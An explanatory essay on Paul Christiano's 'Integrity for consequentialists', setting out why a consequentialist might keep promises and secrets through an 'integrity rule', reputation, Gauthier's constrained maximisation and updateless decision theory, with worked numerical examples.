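# Christiano's "Integrity for consequentialists": why keep commitments when breaking them pays

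## Why promises are hard for consequentialists, and the rule Christiano proposed

*Integrity for consequentialists* is a short essay by Paul Christiano, a computer scientist known mainly for research on AI safety, published on his blog, The Sideways View, on 14 November 2016. It takes up the old ethical problem of how someone who judges acts only by their results can still be trusted.

Consequentialism is the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines a strict version, act consequentialism, on which an act is right if and only if it yields a greater balance of good over bad, counting everyone, than anything else the agent could have done on that occasion. Utilitarianism, the best-known form of consequentialism, takes the good to be happiness or welfare. Under act consequentialism, having made a promise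 is not in itself a reason to keep it. If breaking a promise is wrong, it is wrong because of its effects on people from now on.

Suppose Ana agrees to help Ben move house on Saturday, and Ben agrees to help Ana paint her flat on Sunday. Ana carries boxes all Saturday. On Sunday morning Ben learns that a food bank needs volunteers, and that he would do somewhat more good there than by painting. He has already had Ana's help whatever he does now, so it makes no difference to his choice. Unless Ana's annoyance or the harm to his reputation outweighs the extra good, leaving her to paint alone has the best results. And if Ana can foresee all this, she won't carry the boxes, and they will both miss an exchange that would have left them better off.

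Thomas Hobbes warned in the seventeenth century that whoever performs first in such a bargain has no assurance that the other will perform afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) reproduces the passage. Hobbes blamed ambition, avarice and anger. Ben has none of these, but his benevolence is enough to remove that assurance.

One response is to hide the reasoning. Henry Sidgwick, the leading utilitarian of the late nineteenth century, accepted that secrecy can make right an act that would be wrong in the open, and thought this opinion should itself be kept fairly quiet. Piper (1978), in *Utility, Publicity and Manipulation*, explains why utilitarians face pressure to conceal their views. Neighbours who know that someone is a utilitarian can work out when that person will break the common rules. The breach is then no longer secret and no longer has the results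 that justified it. So a utilitarian living among other people must either hide their utilitarianism or give up the close relationships that would reveal it.

### Hodgson's circle and Lewis's reply

*Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967), by D. H. Hodgson, considers a society of perfectly rational act-utilitarians who all know that the others are act-utilitarians too. Suppose one of them makes a promise to another. As Piper sets out the argument, a promised act does more good than the same act without a promise only if the promisee expects it more, because the good of a promise lies in people's reliance on it. But the promisee knows that the promisor does only what is best, so she will expect the act more only if the promise has made it best. So he can't tell whether keeping his word is best until he knows what she expects, and she can't expect him to keep it until she knows whether keeping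 it is best. The promise therefore creates no expectation, and without one he has no reason to keep it. Hodgson thought that truth-telling would collapse in the same way.

David Lewis replied to Hodgson in 1972, in "Utilitarianism and Truthfulness", with a case of two rational act-utilitarians in separate rooms. Each has a red button and a green one, and things go well only if both press the same colour. One sends the other a message saying that they are choosing red. On Hodgson's reasoning the message is useless, since the receiver has no reason to believe it and the sender therefore has no reason to make it true. Lewis answered that Hodgson had tacitly limited his utilitarians to the premises stated in the description of the case. A rational utilitarian can also know that the other person tells the truth whenever giving people true beliefs does good. That knowledge is consistent with everything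 Hodgson stipulated, and it leads the receiver to press red.

Allan Gibbard made a similar argument about promises in his 1971 Harvard dissertation. In his example, two people who have agreed to play tennis can ask whether people in their society have kept such agreements before. If everyone has only just converted to utilitarianism, the two can keep their agreement to teach others what to expect.

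Piper objects that both replies assume what is in dispute. Hodgson denies that truthfulness or a record of kept agreements could ever get started among known act-utilitarians, so neither Lewis nor Gibbard may begin from one. Piper maintained this objection in a later book, *Rationality and the Structure of the Self*, but her own restatement of the circle suggests a more even result. She reduces it to two conditionals. If keeping the promise is best, the promisee expects it, and if the promisee expects it, keeping it is best. Both conditionals hold in a world where people rely on promises and keep them, and also in a world where people do neither. They therefore allow promise-keeping, as Lewis argues, but Hodgson is right that they don't guarantee it. Real people start out relying on promises and keeping them because they grow up among others who do.

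That does not help much with Ben. The two people at the buttons both want to match, so neither gains by betraying the message once it has arrived. But Ben, or the world, does gain if he stays away on Sunday. Ana had grounds to carry the boxes because of the long history of kept promises. That history gives Ben a reason to show up only insofar as he wants to avoid whatever damage his one absence would do to it.

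Peter Singer, in another reply to Hodgson from 1972, argued that supporting such a useful practice is itself a reason to keep a promise. Peped's *Summary* (2015), a teaching digest of Singer's paper, points out that this reason may be weak, since breaking one promise does little harm to the practice and many good causes would outweigh that harm. Hodgson had accepted that utilitarians could train themselves to keep promises by habit, but he thought this meant giving up part of utilitarianism, because the habit would lead them to do things they knew were second best.

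### The integrity rule

Christiano proposes roughly this kind of amendment, but his modifies the calculation, whereas Hodgson's habit would have replaced it. *Integrity for consequentialists* starts from ordinary consequentialist choice, in which you work out what each option would lead to and take the one whose results you like best. The essay's one change is that when Christiano imagines picking an option, he pretends that "picking it causes everyone to know" that he is "the kind of person who picks that option".

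As a formula, with *a* for an act, *c* for the circumstances and EV for expected value (the average goodness of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities), the two ways of choosing are:

- Ordinary reckoning: choose the *a* that maximises EV(*a*, given what others actually believed about you).
- Integrity rule: choose the *a* that maximises EV(*a*, supposing others knew beforehand that you would do *a* in *c*).

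In the second line, you assess each option, whether keeping a promise or breaking it, as if people knew you would choose it. The formula includes the circumstances because you suppose that people know how you behave under particular conditions, including your reasons for making an exception.

In Christiano's example, a friend has told you a secret in confidence, and you could do a little good by passing it on. Suppose, using invented numbers, that hearing the secret was worth 20, because it let you help her, and that passing it on would add 5.

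| | Ordinary reckoning | Integrity rule |
|---|---|---|
| Leak the secret | 20 + 5 = 25 | 0 |
| Keep silent | 20 | 20 |

Your friend has already spoken, so by the ordinary calculation you have the 20 whatever you do, and leaking is the better choice. Under the integrity rule, you evaluate leaking as if she had known you would leak. She would then have told you nothing, and you would have neither the 20 nor the 5.

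The obvious objection is that your friend has already told you the secret. *Integrity for consequentialists* concedes that the imagined effect runs backwards in time and may contradict what you have seen. Christiano's answer is to choose "as if I did not yet know whether you would share it". This doesn't require believing that your silence today caused your friend to confide in you last week. You decide by asking which way of treating secrets would have turned out better, judged from the moment before she spoke. Part of Christiano's case for setting aside a fact you know rests on updateless decision theory, the theory that one should follow the policy that looked best before one learned which situation one is in.

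In places the essay instead treats never having heard the secret as an extra loss to subtract from the benefit of leaking, and describes this loss as usually larger than the benefit. With a benefit of 5 and a loss of 20, you keep the secret under either method. With a benefit of 500, subtracting 20 still favors leaking. The formula still gives leaking a score of 0, because someone who never hears a secret can do no good by passing it on. The formula seems closer to the instruction to choose as if you did not yet know.

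The formula also needs the probability *p* that your friend would have confided in you anyway, which the table set to zero. Leaking for a benefit of 5 is worth *p* × 25, and beats silence only if *p* is above 80 per cent. Leaking for a benefit of 500 is worth *p* × 520, and beats silence once *p* passes about 4 per cent. If your friend would want you to speak up when so much was at stake, *p* is well above 4 per cent. If your friend confides a plan to commit a crime, it may not be, and then the formula favours silence so long as hearing the secret had any value at all. Christiano does not discuss this unwelcome result.

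The same feature permits a person to break some promises. You have promised to meet a friend for lunch, and on the way you find a stranger who will die without your help. If your friend had known all along that you would miss lunch to save a life, she would still have made the appointment and would not have minded. Her knowing would have done no harm, so you only have to weigh the stranger's life against a spoiled lunch.

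An ordinary act-utilitarian agrees about such cases. The textbook chapter *What Makes Things Right* describes a driver who abandons a promised airport run to take someone to hospital, and justifies this by weighing a death against a missed flight. The two views differ when the reason for breaking the promise is slight. Suppose you could cancel on your friend to attend a slightly more useful meeting. An act-utilitarian would cancel if the gain exceeded the friend's annoyance. Under the integrity rule, you must also ask whether she would have kept the hour free if she had known that you cancel whenever anything a little better turns up. She probably would not have.

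When a reader asked for an example, Christiano applied this test to saying something unkind about an absent person. He considers it acceptable if that person would "be fine knowing" that he says such things under such conditions. A promise therefore has no special standing in his view. He weighs the harm of breaking it, which is often very large, against the benefits.

Sidgwick thought secrecy could justify an act that would be wrong if done openly. It cannot for anyone who chooses this way, because they evaluate every act as though people had known about it in advance.

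Christiano does not mention Hodgson, but the rule also goes some way towards breaking the circle. Hodgson's promisor cannot judge the value of keeping his word until he knows what the promisee expects. A promisor who follows the integrity rule does not need to know this, because he evaluates each option together with the effects of her expecting him to choose it. If the promise was worth making, keeping it and being expected to keep it is better than breaking it and being expected to break it. A promisee who knows that he reasons this way therefore has grounds to rely on him. The drawback, which Hodgson identified, is that such a person will sometimes pass over the act that would do the most good given everything now known.

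Taken literally, the rule supports conclusions it shouldn't, and *Integrity for consequentialists* calls the simple statement of it an approximation. Suppose two people are trying to think of the same number between 1 and 20. If choosing 17 made your partner know that you choose 17, you would be sure to win, and the same is true of every other number. Christiano says he would not reason that way. The game is Lewis's button problem without the message. A friend deciding whether to confide in you has usually formed some view of how discreet you are, so the pretence exaggerates a real connection between what you do and what the friend expects. Your partner in the guessing game has no reason to expect 17, so no such connection exists.

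### The version of 2013

Christiano had published a more abstract forerunner, *Consequentialist-recommendation consequentialism* (Christiano, 2013), on another blog, Rational Altruist, on 23 August 2013. It described a moral theory named T-consequentialism, which recommends whichever act would have the best consequences if T-consequentialism recommended it.

One can apply the definition without already knowing what the theory recommends, even though the definition refers to the theory it defines. For each available act, one supposes that the theory recommends it and works out what would follow. The theory recommends the act that would have the best results if the theory recommended it. For example, if the theory recommended betraying a friend's confidences, the friend would not have trusted someone who follows it. Recommending betrayal therefore has worse results than recommending loyalty,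 so the theory recommends loyalty.

Christiano concluded that T-consequentialism cannot defeat itself in the way Hodgson said act-utilitarianism does, because if it had recommended anything else, the results would have been worse by definition. The argument is sound within its limits, but it rests almost entirely on that definition, which compares the results of different recommendations and leaves open whether people would carry out the chosen one correctly. The case for loyalty also holds only if the friend's trust depends in some way on what the theory recommends. A friend who has never heard of the theory, and cannot read the character of the people who follow it, would confide in them whatever it recommended.

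The 2016 version no longer needs that dependence, because you simply pretend that your friend knows how you treat secrets, even if she has never thought about it. The pretence is also now about the character of one person making one choice, rather than about a theory's recommendation, which would guide everyone who accepted the theory. Someone can therefore use the integrity rule alone, among people who reason quite differently. An academic paper, *Act Consequentialism Without Free Rides*, likewise still evaluates single acts but changes the decision theory people use to choose them. Christiano gave up the short proof in 2016. An act chosen on the pretence that everyone knows can turn out worse than the alternatives when nobody does, so the rule needs support from the ways people actually come to know whom they are dealing with.

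## Reputation, detection and other ordinary reasons to keep faith

Under the integrity rule, you choose as if everyone knew what kind of person you are. But people have to find this out, and they often get it wrong. In *Integrity for consequentialists*, Christiano therefore defends this pretence by starting with the ways people actually form expectations of one another. He lists five and finds a reason to behave well in each.

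| What someone's expectation of you rests on | How your choice bears on it |
|---|---|
| Past dealings with you | Your act will change what this person thinks of you |
| Past dealings with people like you | Your act will change what this person thinks of them, and their choices tend to match yours |
| Your reputation | Your act will add to it |
| Abstract reasoning about what you might do | This person is roughly simulating how you decide, so how you decide affects the answer |
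| Reading your character from your words and body language | Being a certain kind of person makes others likelier to see you as that kind |

The weight of each source varies from case to case. A colleague of ten years relies mostly on past dealings, while a stranger buying your car can judge you by little except your manner. Christiano argues that the total influence must add up to 100 per cent. He concludes that if every source gives you a reason to act well, you can replace them all with a "magical retrocausal influence" and reach basically the same decision.

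The total is 100 per cent almost by definition, since anything that shaped the expectation counts as one of its sources. The conclusion also requires your choice to be closely connected with each source. Let *k* be the degree to which your friend's willingness to confide depends on how you treat secrets, from 0 per cent (not at all) to 100 per cent (completely). With the earlier figures, a gain of 20 from hearing a secret and 5 more from leaking it, silence is better once *k* passes 20 per cent. If leaking would bring 20 instead of 5, *k* has to pass 50 per cent. Pretending that *k* is 100 per cent therefore gives the right answer when the temptation is small, even if your friend reads you rather badly, but it becomes less reliable as the temptation grows.

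Ben's absence on Sunday can reduce Ana's trust in him next month, but it can't affect her earlier decision to carry his boxes. Under causal decision theory, which judges an act only by its effects, Ben should therefore count only her future trust. Christiano acknowledges that some of his reasons apply only because he uses updateless decision theory instead. Counting the trust Ana had already given requires a non-causal argument, based on the match between Ben's choice and her forecast of it.

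The prospect of future trust can still be reason enough to keep a secret. Suppose that after each secret there is a chance *d* that your friend will have another to tell, and that she will stop confiding in you if she discovers a leak. Silence then protects an average of *d*/(1 − *d*) further secrets, each worth 20 to you. If she is sure to discover a leak, this outweighs a gain of 5 from leaking when *d* is above 20 per cent. If she would discover it only half the time, *d* has to be above a third. Most friendships easily meet that condition, but a single meeting between strangers does not, unless other people hear about the leak.

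### Schelling on commitment

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling examined how people make themselves believable. A commitment, in his sense, is a step that removes or penalises some of your own later options in order to change what others expect of you. Schelling remarked that one of a corporation's legal privileges is the "right" to be sued, because a firm that nobody could sue would struggle to make promises that others could rely on. In another example, a kidnapper wants to let his victim go. The victim would promise not to identify him, but would have no reason to keep the promise once free. One solution is for the victim to confess something shameful, which the kidnapper could reveal if the victim broke the promise.

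Most promises have no court or blackmail behind them. According to Schelling, people keep them because they expect to deal with each other again, and the later agreements they would lose by cheating are worth more than the immediate gain. Two people who don't trust each other with one large exchange can create this repetition on purpose by breaking it into many small ones. Each can then test the other's good faith at little risk, and would lose the remaining exchanges by cheating. Someone who bargains with many people also puts their reputation at stake in each negotiation, because the others will learn from how it went.

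Christiano does not cite Schelling, but both argue that the ability to bind yourself is valuable to you. Schelling's devices change what Ben stands to gain or lose on Sunday, so that ordinary calculation favours painting. The integrity rule instead changes how Ben calculates, without changing those gains and losses.

Commitment also makes threats believable, and on threats Christiano has moved closer to the explicit commitment devices that Schelling described. In 2016 he was willing to retaliate, even when doing so harmed him, against people who wronged him because they expected no consequences. In a comment about six years later, he mostly limited this to people who had accepted the possibility of retaliation beforehand, such as by signing a contract or putting down a deposit.

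Reputation is also limited because it depends on what other people know and on their own standards. One forum reader objected that people trust those who respect ordinary notions of integrity, whatever better notion a theorist might devise. Friends tell each other "I'll be there for you whatever happens", and someone who listed the exceptions would seem odd and earn less trust. Christiano replied that the assurance is straightforward if you mean what the listener will take you to mean. That deals with the example, but Ben's reputation could still suffer if he misses Sunday for a reason Ana would have accepted, because her friends may hear only that he didn't turn up.

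### Gauthier on partly readable characters

Reputation depends on some record of past conduct. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier asked whether keeping agreements could be advantageous even in a single encounter. Esmaeili (2021) recounts in *Prisoner Dilemma in maximization constrained* that Gauthier began from Hobbes's reply to the "Foole", who thinks it reasonable to break an agreement whenever doing so is to his advantage.

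Gauthier compared two kinds of people. A straightforward maximiser always does what is best for themselves given what others are doing. A constrained maximiser keeps to mutually beneficial arrangements with people they expect to do the same, and otherwise acts like a straightforward maximiser. Gauthier assumed that people are "translucent", meaning that others can tell which kind they are with fair accuracy but not certainty.

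The two kinds meet in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. On a scale from 0 to 1, someone who defects against a cooperator gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. The other symbols are:

- *u′*: what each gets if both defect.
- *u″*: what each gets if both cooperate, which is more than *u′* and less than 1.
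- *r*: the proportion of constrained maximisers in the population.
- *p*: the probability that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate.
- *q*: the probability that a constrained maximiser fails to recognise a straightforward one, who recognises and exploits them.

Both kinds start from *u′*. A constrained maximiser gains *u″* − *u′* by cooperating with another of the same kind and loses *u′* when exploited. A straightforward maximiser gains 1 − *u′* by exploiting someone. Their expected results are:

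- Constrained: *u′* + *rp*(*u″* − *u′*) − (1 − *r*)*qu′*
- Straightforward: *u′* + *rq*(1 − *u′*)

The first exceeds the second, after dividing through by *rq*(*u″* − *u′*), when

*p*/*q* > (1 − *u′*)/(*u″* − *u′*) + (1 − *r*)*u′*/[*r*(*u″* − *u′*)].

The first term on the right reflects the temptation to exploit cooperators, and the second reflects the risk of meeting exploiters. With *u′* = 1/3 and *u″* = 2/3, the right-hand side becomes 2 + (1 − *r*)/*r*. Successful cooperation must then be more than 3 times as probable as exploitation if half the population are constrained maximisers, and more than 11 times as probable if only one person in ten is.

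Suppose that everyone judges everyone else correctly with the same probability *a*, and that their judgements are independent. Then *p* is *a*² and *q* is *a*(1 − *a*), so *p*/*q* is *a*/(1 − *a*). Constrained maximisers come out ahead in the evenly divided population if people judge correctly more than 75 per cent of the time, and in the mostly hostile one if they do so more than about 92 per cent of the time. In *Morals by Convention*, Chiotis (2012) treats constrained maximisation as rational only when people know each other's dispositions or can guess them with high probability.

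The model gives a precise form to the last row of Christiano's list. Its central assumption, as Koons (1994) explains in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, is that you are more likely to pass for a constrained maximiser if you really are one. The integrity rule also resembles Gauthier's in that it does not tell you to cooperate with known cheats, because a cheat who knew you would cooperate anyway would take advantage of you.

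Gauthier's argument covers only simultaneous exchanges, according to *On the Possibility of Ex-Ante Constrained Maximization* (Eroğlu, 2026). But Ana and Ben act in turn, like the two farmers in a David Hume passage that appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. The farmers' corn ripens a day apart, and both lose their harvests because they don't trust each other. The same method of calculation gives a simpler condition for Ben. He acts second, so nobody can exploit him and the second term disappears. With the payoffs above, being trustworthy leaves him better off if it makes Ana more than twice as likely to help.

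Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, improves Gauthier's model by allowing for accidental exploitation, but still finds the argument defective. Franssen suggests that the argument can be read as applying only to one rational person who joins a population of simple rule-followers. This reading fits the formula, which treats *r*, *p* and *q* as fixed. If everyone were choosing a disposition at once, each person's best choice would depend on what the others chose, and a lone cooperator among straightforward maximisers would have nobody to cooperate with.

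Even a favourable ratio doesn't settle what Ben should do on Sunday. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of why anyone should expect people to carry out a visible intention when ignoring it would benefit them. Gauthier relies on a lasting disposition for this reason, and Koons notes that Gauthier assumes people can change how they make decisions. If Ben made that change before he met Ana, he will paint, and she may well have seen that he would. But if he can freely change back on Sunday morning, she had less evidence that he would paint. The model gives people a reason to become trustworthy, but it gives someone who hasn't done so no reason to return a favour.

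### When discovery is unlikely

Christiano thinks the reasons for good behaviour weaken much more slowly than the chance of discovery falls. In his example, Bob is tempted to treat Alice badly, and she has either a 50 per cent or a 5 per cent chance of noticing. Christiano expects her reaction, if she notices, to be about ten times as strong in the second case.

Christiano argues that if Alice catches Bob a tenth as often, she needs a penalty ten times as large to deter him equally, or somewhat less if imposing large penalties hurts her disproportionately. She also has about a tenth as much evidence on how people behave when discovery is unlikely, so each new piece counts for nearly ten times as much. For example, if her initial assumption counts as much as two cases, one case among 100 has a weight of 1/102 and one among 10 has a weight of 1/12, which is 8.5 times as great. Christiano also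 thinks people are especially suspicious of someone who cheats when discovery is unlikely, and take such cheating as better evidence of real character.

Bob's expected loss is the chance of discovery, *c*, multiplied by the size of Alice's reaction. The table uses an invented size of 10 for her reaction when *c* is 50 per cent, and compares three assumptions about how that size changes with *c*.

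| Chance of discovery | Cost if the reaction is constant | Cost if it grows as *c*^(−0.8) | Cost if it grows as 1/*c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 3.2 | 5 |
| 0.5% | 0.05 | 2.0 | 5 |

If the chance of discovery falls from 50 to 5 per cent and the reaction to discovery becomes ten times as strong, the expected loss does not change. If the reaction grows only in proportion to *c*^(−0.8), where *c* is the chance of discovery, it becomes 6.3 times as strong, and the expected loss falls to about 63 per cent of its original level. On that second assumption, a one-in-a-million chance of discovery still leaves about 7 per cent of the expected loss at a 50 per cent chance.

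These figures help explain two graphs in *Integrity for consequentialists*, whose vertical axis is the cost of behaving badly. The first shows the view Christiano rejects, that the cost falls gradually towards zero as secrecy increases. On that view, someone who would behave badly in perfect secrecy should behave at least slightly badly whenever secrecy seems likely. In the second, the cost changes rapidly only near the extreme where nobody could find out.

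A forum reader thought Christiano's own reasons implied that the line on his graph should slope the other way. Christiano replied that the axis showed the cost of being a jerk, and agreed that the cost of being seen as one should rise as discovery becomes less likely. The reader also doubted that people consider a wrongdoer's chances of discovery when they assign blame. Doing so makes sense for a utilitarian setting penalties, but ordinary resentment doesn't work like that. Christiano answered in general terms that he had tried to show that the right behaviour depends less on context than one might expect. The reader added that people can hardly tell what chance of discovery a wrongdoer expected, and often suppose that rule-breakers assume they will get away with it. Christiano did not respond to this point.

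Experiments support the reader's doubt. In "Why Do We Punish?" (2002), the psychologists Kevin Carlsmith, John Darley and Paul Robinson asked people how severely to punish various offences. Their answers depended heavily on how serious the offence was and hardly at all on how likely it was to be detected. Sentencing a stranger differs from deciding whether to trust a friend again, so the result counts more against Christiano's point about deterrence than against his point about character. Still, a tenfold increase looks too high as a general estimate.

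Bob may have reason to be careful even if Alice's reaction doesn't grow. The reader thought that trust is hard to build and that a breach has lasting effects, though people will usually forgive one lapse. If Alice would end a friendship worth 200 to Bob, a 5 per cent chance of discovery gives him an expected loss of 10. This gives Bob a strong reason to keep faith with close friends, but little reason to keep faith with people whose goodwill he can do without.

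### Trade without contracts

Christiano also argues that integrity is efficient. People who can make commitments can make mutually beneficial exchanges, and many more if they needn't spell the commitments out. Ana and Ben didn't discuss what would happen if the paint ran out or Ben hurt his back, but relied on each other to be reasonable. A person who honours only the literal wording of a promise offers little of this benefit, and Christiano considers such a person only a marginally better ally than someone with no scruples. He has also noticed that the people he knows who take promises most seriously hardly ever make them.

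Christiano concludes that if complete integrity is best for society, and something close to it would be best for him personally, he will choose complete integrity. He regards this as a way to benefit the people around him with little sacrifice, and expects some of the benefit to return to him. That is appealing when the sacrifice is his own. In Ben's case the food bank loses out, so Ben needs grounds for thinking that being reliable does more good in the long run than the hours he could free by letting people down.

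A simple policy also saves effort and prevents mistakes. Suppose that leaking a secret gains you 5 if nobody finds out and loses you 20 if somebody does. If you leak whenever you feel confident of secrecy, you must be right more than 80 per cent of the time to come out ahead. Christiano adds that integrity works best when it is unconditional, and that emotions such as the desire to behave honourably already push people towards it. He usually just tries to act with integrity, without calculating. This habit saves effort because applying the integrity rule exactly would mean estimating what a friend would have done had she known how you behave, which can be as hard as estimating the chance that she will find out.

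## Updateless decision theory and promises nobody will check

Most reasons for keeping commitments weaken if nobody can find out what you do. *Integrity for consequentialists* considers a case in which nobody will ever learn what you did, and the people affected know nothing about you and have never dealt with you or anyone like you. Christiano asks whether he should then go back to being "a consequentialist jerk". He doesn't quite answer, but replies that such a case has to be extreme in every respect at once.

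Real promises that nobody will check are seldom so extreme. Suppose a dying friend asks you to burn her diaries unread, and you promise. Nobody else knows they exist, and you think reading them would do a little good. Your friend will never find out what you did, but she had known you for thirty years, and her peace of mind depended on her prediction of what you would do. Whether that prediction gives you a reason to burn the diaries after her death depends on your decision theory.

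### Parfit's hitchhiker

The standard test case comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. You are dying of thirst in the desert when a driver stops. You are both selfish, and he is very good at reading faces. He will take you to town only if he believes you will pay him $1,000 when you get there. Once you arrive, he has no way to make you pay.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), only the effects of an act count. Once you are in town, paying only loses you $1,000, so you would refuse. In the desert you already know you would refuse, so you can't honestly say you will pay. The driver can tell, and leaves you there.

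Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act you would be happiest to learn you had chosen, even if it causes nothing good. *Act Consequentialism Without Free Rides* illustrates how this differs from CDT with a gene that both protects people from kidney disease and inclines them to take vitamins. Under EDT you should take the vitamins because doing so is a sign of good health, whereas under CDT you should save your money because the vitamins don't affect your health. EDT doesn't save the hitchhiker either. Paying is a sign that the driver trusted you, but in town you already know that he did, so learning that you will pay tells you only that you will be $1,000 poorer. You would therefore refuse, and the driver, foreseeing this, leaves you to die in the desert.

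Updateless decision theory (UDT) recommends the policy that looked best before you knew whether the driver would take you. Wei Dai proposed it in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong. Dai models a decision-maker as a program that takes all its memories and perceptions as input and returns an output. In this model, the world is a larger program that may run the decision-maker's program in several places, including inside a prediction of what it will do. Your choice therefore determines the result everywhere the same calculation occurs.

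Dai's 2009 version looks for the best output for the one input received. A later revision compares whole policies, and McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out both versions formally. The revised procedure has five steps:

1. List the policies. Each one assigns an act to every observation you might make.
2. For each policy, estimate how probable each course of events would be if you followed it. Use your prior, meaning the beliefs you held before observing anything.
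3. Multiply the value of each course of events by its probability, and add up the results.
4. Keep the policy with the highest total.
5. Make your observation and do what that policy assigns to it.

The score of a policy *f* is EU(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) *U*(*E*), where *E* is a possible course of events, *M*(*f*, *E*) is its probability if you follow *f*, and *U*(*E*) is its value.

The only choice the hitchhiker has to plan is what to do in town. Suppose rescue is worth $1,000,000 to the hitchhiker and the driver reads people correctly 90 per cent of the time.

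- Pay: 0.9 × (1,000,000 − 1,000) = 899,100
- Refuse: 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 100,000

Paying is the better policy. In town you can see that you are safe, but you don't recalculate at the fifth step, so you pay.

In one of Dai's own examples, a reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you $10,000, provided that you would have handed over $100 on heads. The coin lands heads, and the predictor asks for the $100. Paying is the better policy if being a payer raises your chance of winning the prize on tails by more than one percentage point. The LessWrong reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that followers of CDT and EDT refuse at this point, although they would have favoured agreeing to pay before the toss.

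The hitchhiker got a ride, but here you pay for a prize that exists only in a world where the coin fell differently. Dai suggested that a general decision theory should allow for every mathematically possible world being real, and in a comment on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* recalled being explicit about such assumptions from the start. You don't need those assumptions in the case of the diaries, because your friend actually died reassured.

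### How well people have to predict you

Let *a* be the driver's accuracy, *L* the value of the rescue and *c* the cost of paying. The policy of paying is worth *a*(*L* − *c*) and the policy of refusing is worth (1 − *a*)*L*. Paying is therefore better when

*a* > *L*/(2*L* − *c*).

| Value of the rescue | Accuracy needed when paying costs $1,000 |
|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | 50.025% |
| $10,000 | 52.6% |
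| $2,000 | 66.7% |
| $1,100 | 91.7% |

When your life is at stake, the driver's judgement of you needs to be only slightly better than a coin toss. Everyday favours are more like the lower rows, since the help you get is often worth only a little more than the help you owe. Strangers are also poor at spotting lies. In "Accuracy of Deception Judgments" (2006), the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo reviewed experiments on lie detection and found that people correctly distinguished lies from truths about 54 per cent of the time. At that accuracy, the help you get has to be worth almost seven times as much as the help you owe.

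Most people also help by default, which makes their help depend less on your character. Let *p* be the chance that someone helps you if you return favours, and *q* the chance if you don't. Returning the favour is the better policy when *c*/*L* is less than 1 − *q*/*p*. Suppose a colleague has a 90 per cent chance of covering your shift if you return favours and an 85 per cent chance if you don't. Returning the favour is then the better policy only if you lose less by it than about 6 per cent of what you gained. Under the integrity rule, you imagine that the colleague knows how you treat favours. If she would never cover for someone who doesn't return them, *q* is zero, and returning the favour is better whenever you lose less than you gained.

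Forecasts alone therefore give you a strong reason to keep a promise to an old friend who reads you well, hardly any reason to keep one to a stranger, and no reason to keep one to someone gullible enough to believe any promise. This result is uncomfortable because gullible people most need others to be honest. An updateless person would need other reasons to keep promises to them, such as concern for their welfare or the effect on what people expect of others like the promiser.

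### Where the integrity rule goes wrong

UDT handles the number-guessing game better than the integrity rule, because under UDT you have to ask how your partner will choose. If your partner picks at random, your chance of matching is 1 in 20 whatever you pick. If your partner is an exact copy of you in the same position, every number wins. Most real partners are somewhere in between, so you would do best to look for a number that stands out to both of you.

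*Integrity for consequentialists* also makes an exception for threats. Christiano says that if you invade Latvia, he won't bomb Moscow on the theory that being so vindictive would have guaranteed your restraint. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an invasion does 10 units of harm, that bombing Moscow would add 1,000, and that the chance of invasion is 20 per cent if nobody threatens to retaliate. The expected harm without retaliation is then 2 units. A policy of bombing leads to 1,010 units of harm whenever deterrence fails, so it is better only if it reduces the chance of invasion to below about 0.2 per cent. The integrity rule in effect assumes that the chance falls to zero.

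For such cases, Christiano refers readers to UDT, his other arguments and "a reasonable account of logical uncertainty". Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about things you could in principle work out by thinking, such as what conclusion someone else's reasoning will reach. Dai had left how to handle it as an open problem in 2009 and assumed a "mathematical intuition" that supplies the probabilities. So nobody could apply the exact theory to a hard case, which is a good practical reason for using an approximation.

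Christiano discussed the approximation again in a later interview with Robert Wiblin on the *80,000 Hours* podcast. He said that it looks rather silly at first, but that the full analysis had ended up much closer to it than he would have guessed. Asked how decision theory should affect people's lives, he stressed that almost every such choice involves complicated empirical questions, and guessed that decision theory explains perhaps a third of the variation.

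He also thought the dispute over updatelessness was largely about words. Most causal decision theorists would agree that you should become the kind of person who pays the driver, if you can, but they wouldn't call the payment itself right. He saw the dispute between CDT and EDT as separate, since a person can be updateless while holding either view. Christiano had already allowed for the disagreement over updatelessness in the 2016 essay, where he considered UDT correct or, failing that, "the way that you should decide to make decisions".

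### Surgeons, boycotts and people who reason alike

Judith Jarvis Thomson's transplant case is a much harsher test of secrecy. A surgeon could save five patients by killing a healthy traveller for his organs, and nobody would suspect her. *Consequentialism Need Not Be Nearsighted*, a 2011 LessWrong post, concedes that causal decision theory would favour the killing but argues that updateless decision theory would not. If updateless reasoning led surgeons to kill, people could work that out without discovering any murders, and they would avoid hospitals. The post recommends asking what would happen if "everyone at least as smart as me deduces" what you would do, which is very close to the integrity rule Christiano proposed five years later.

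The argument exaggerates how closely patients' trust depends on their surgeon's decision theory, since few patients deduce anything from it. A commenter gave a more convincing example. A gay social worker sometimes saw friends leave a club with clients he knew were HIV-positive. He said nothing, because people who thought professionals broke confidences, even to save lives, wouldn't get tested. Clients form views about whether a profession keeps secrets, even if they know nothing about how any one member reasons.

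Another reader proposed replacing the secret murder with a law that allowed the police to kill people openly for their organs. Patients would have no special reason to avoid hospitals, yet the law seems as horrifying as the murder. Others replied that people would ruin their health or refuse genetic tests to avoid being killed. One reader was willing to vote for the law if it didn't make people afraid. The integrity rule doesn't help here because it works by removing the advantage of acting in secret. If an act is already public, you are left with ordinary consequentialist reasoning.

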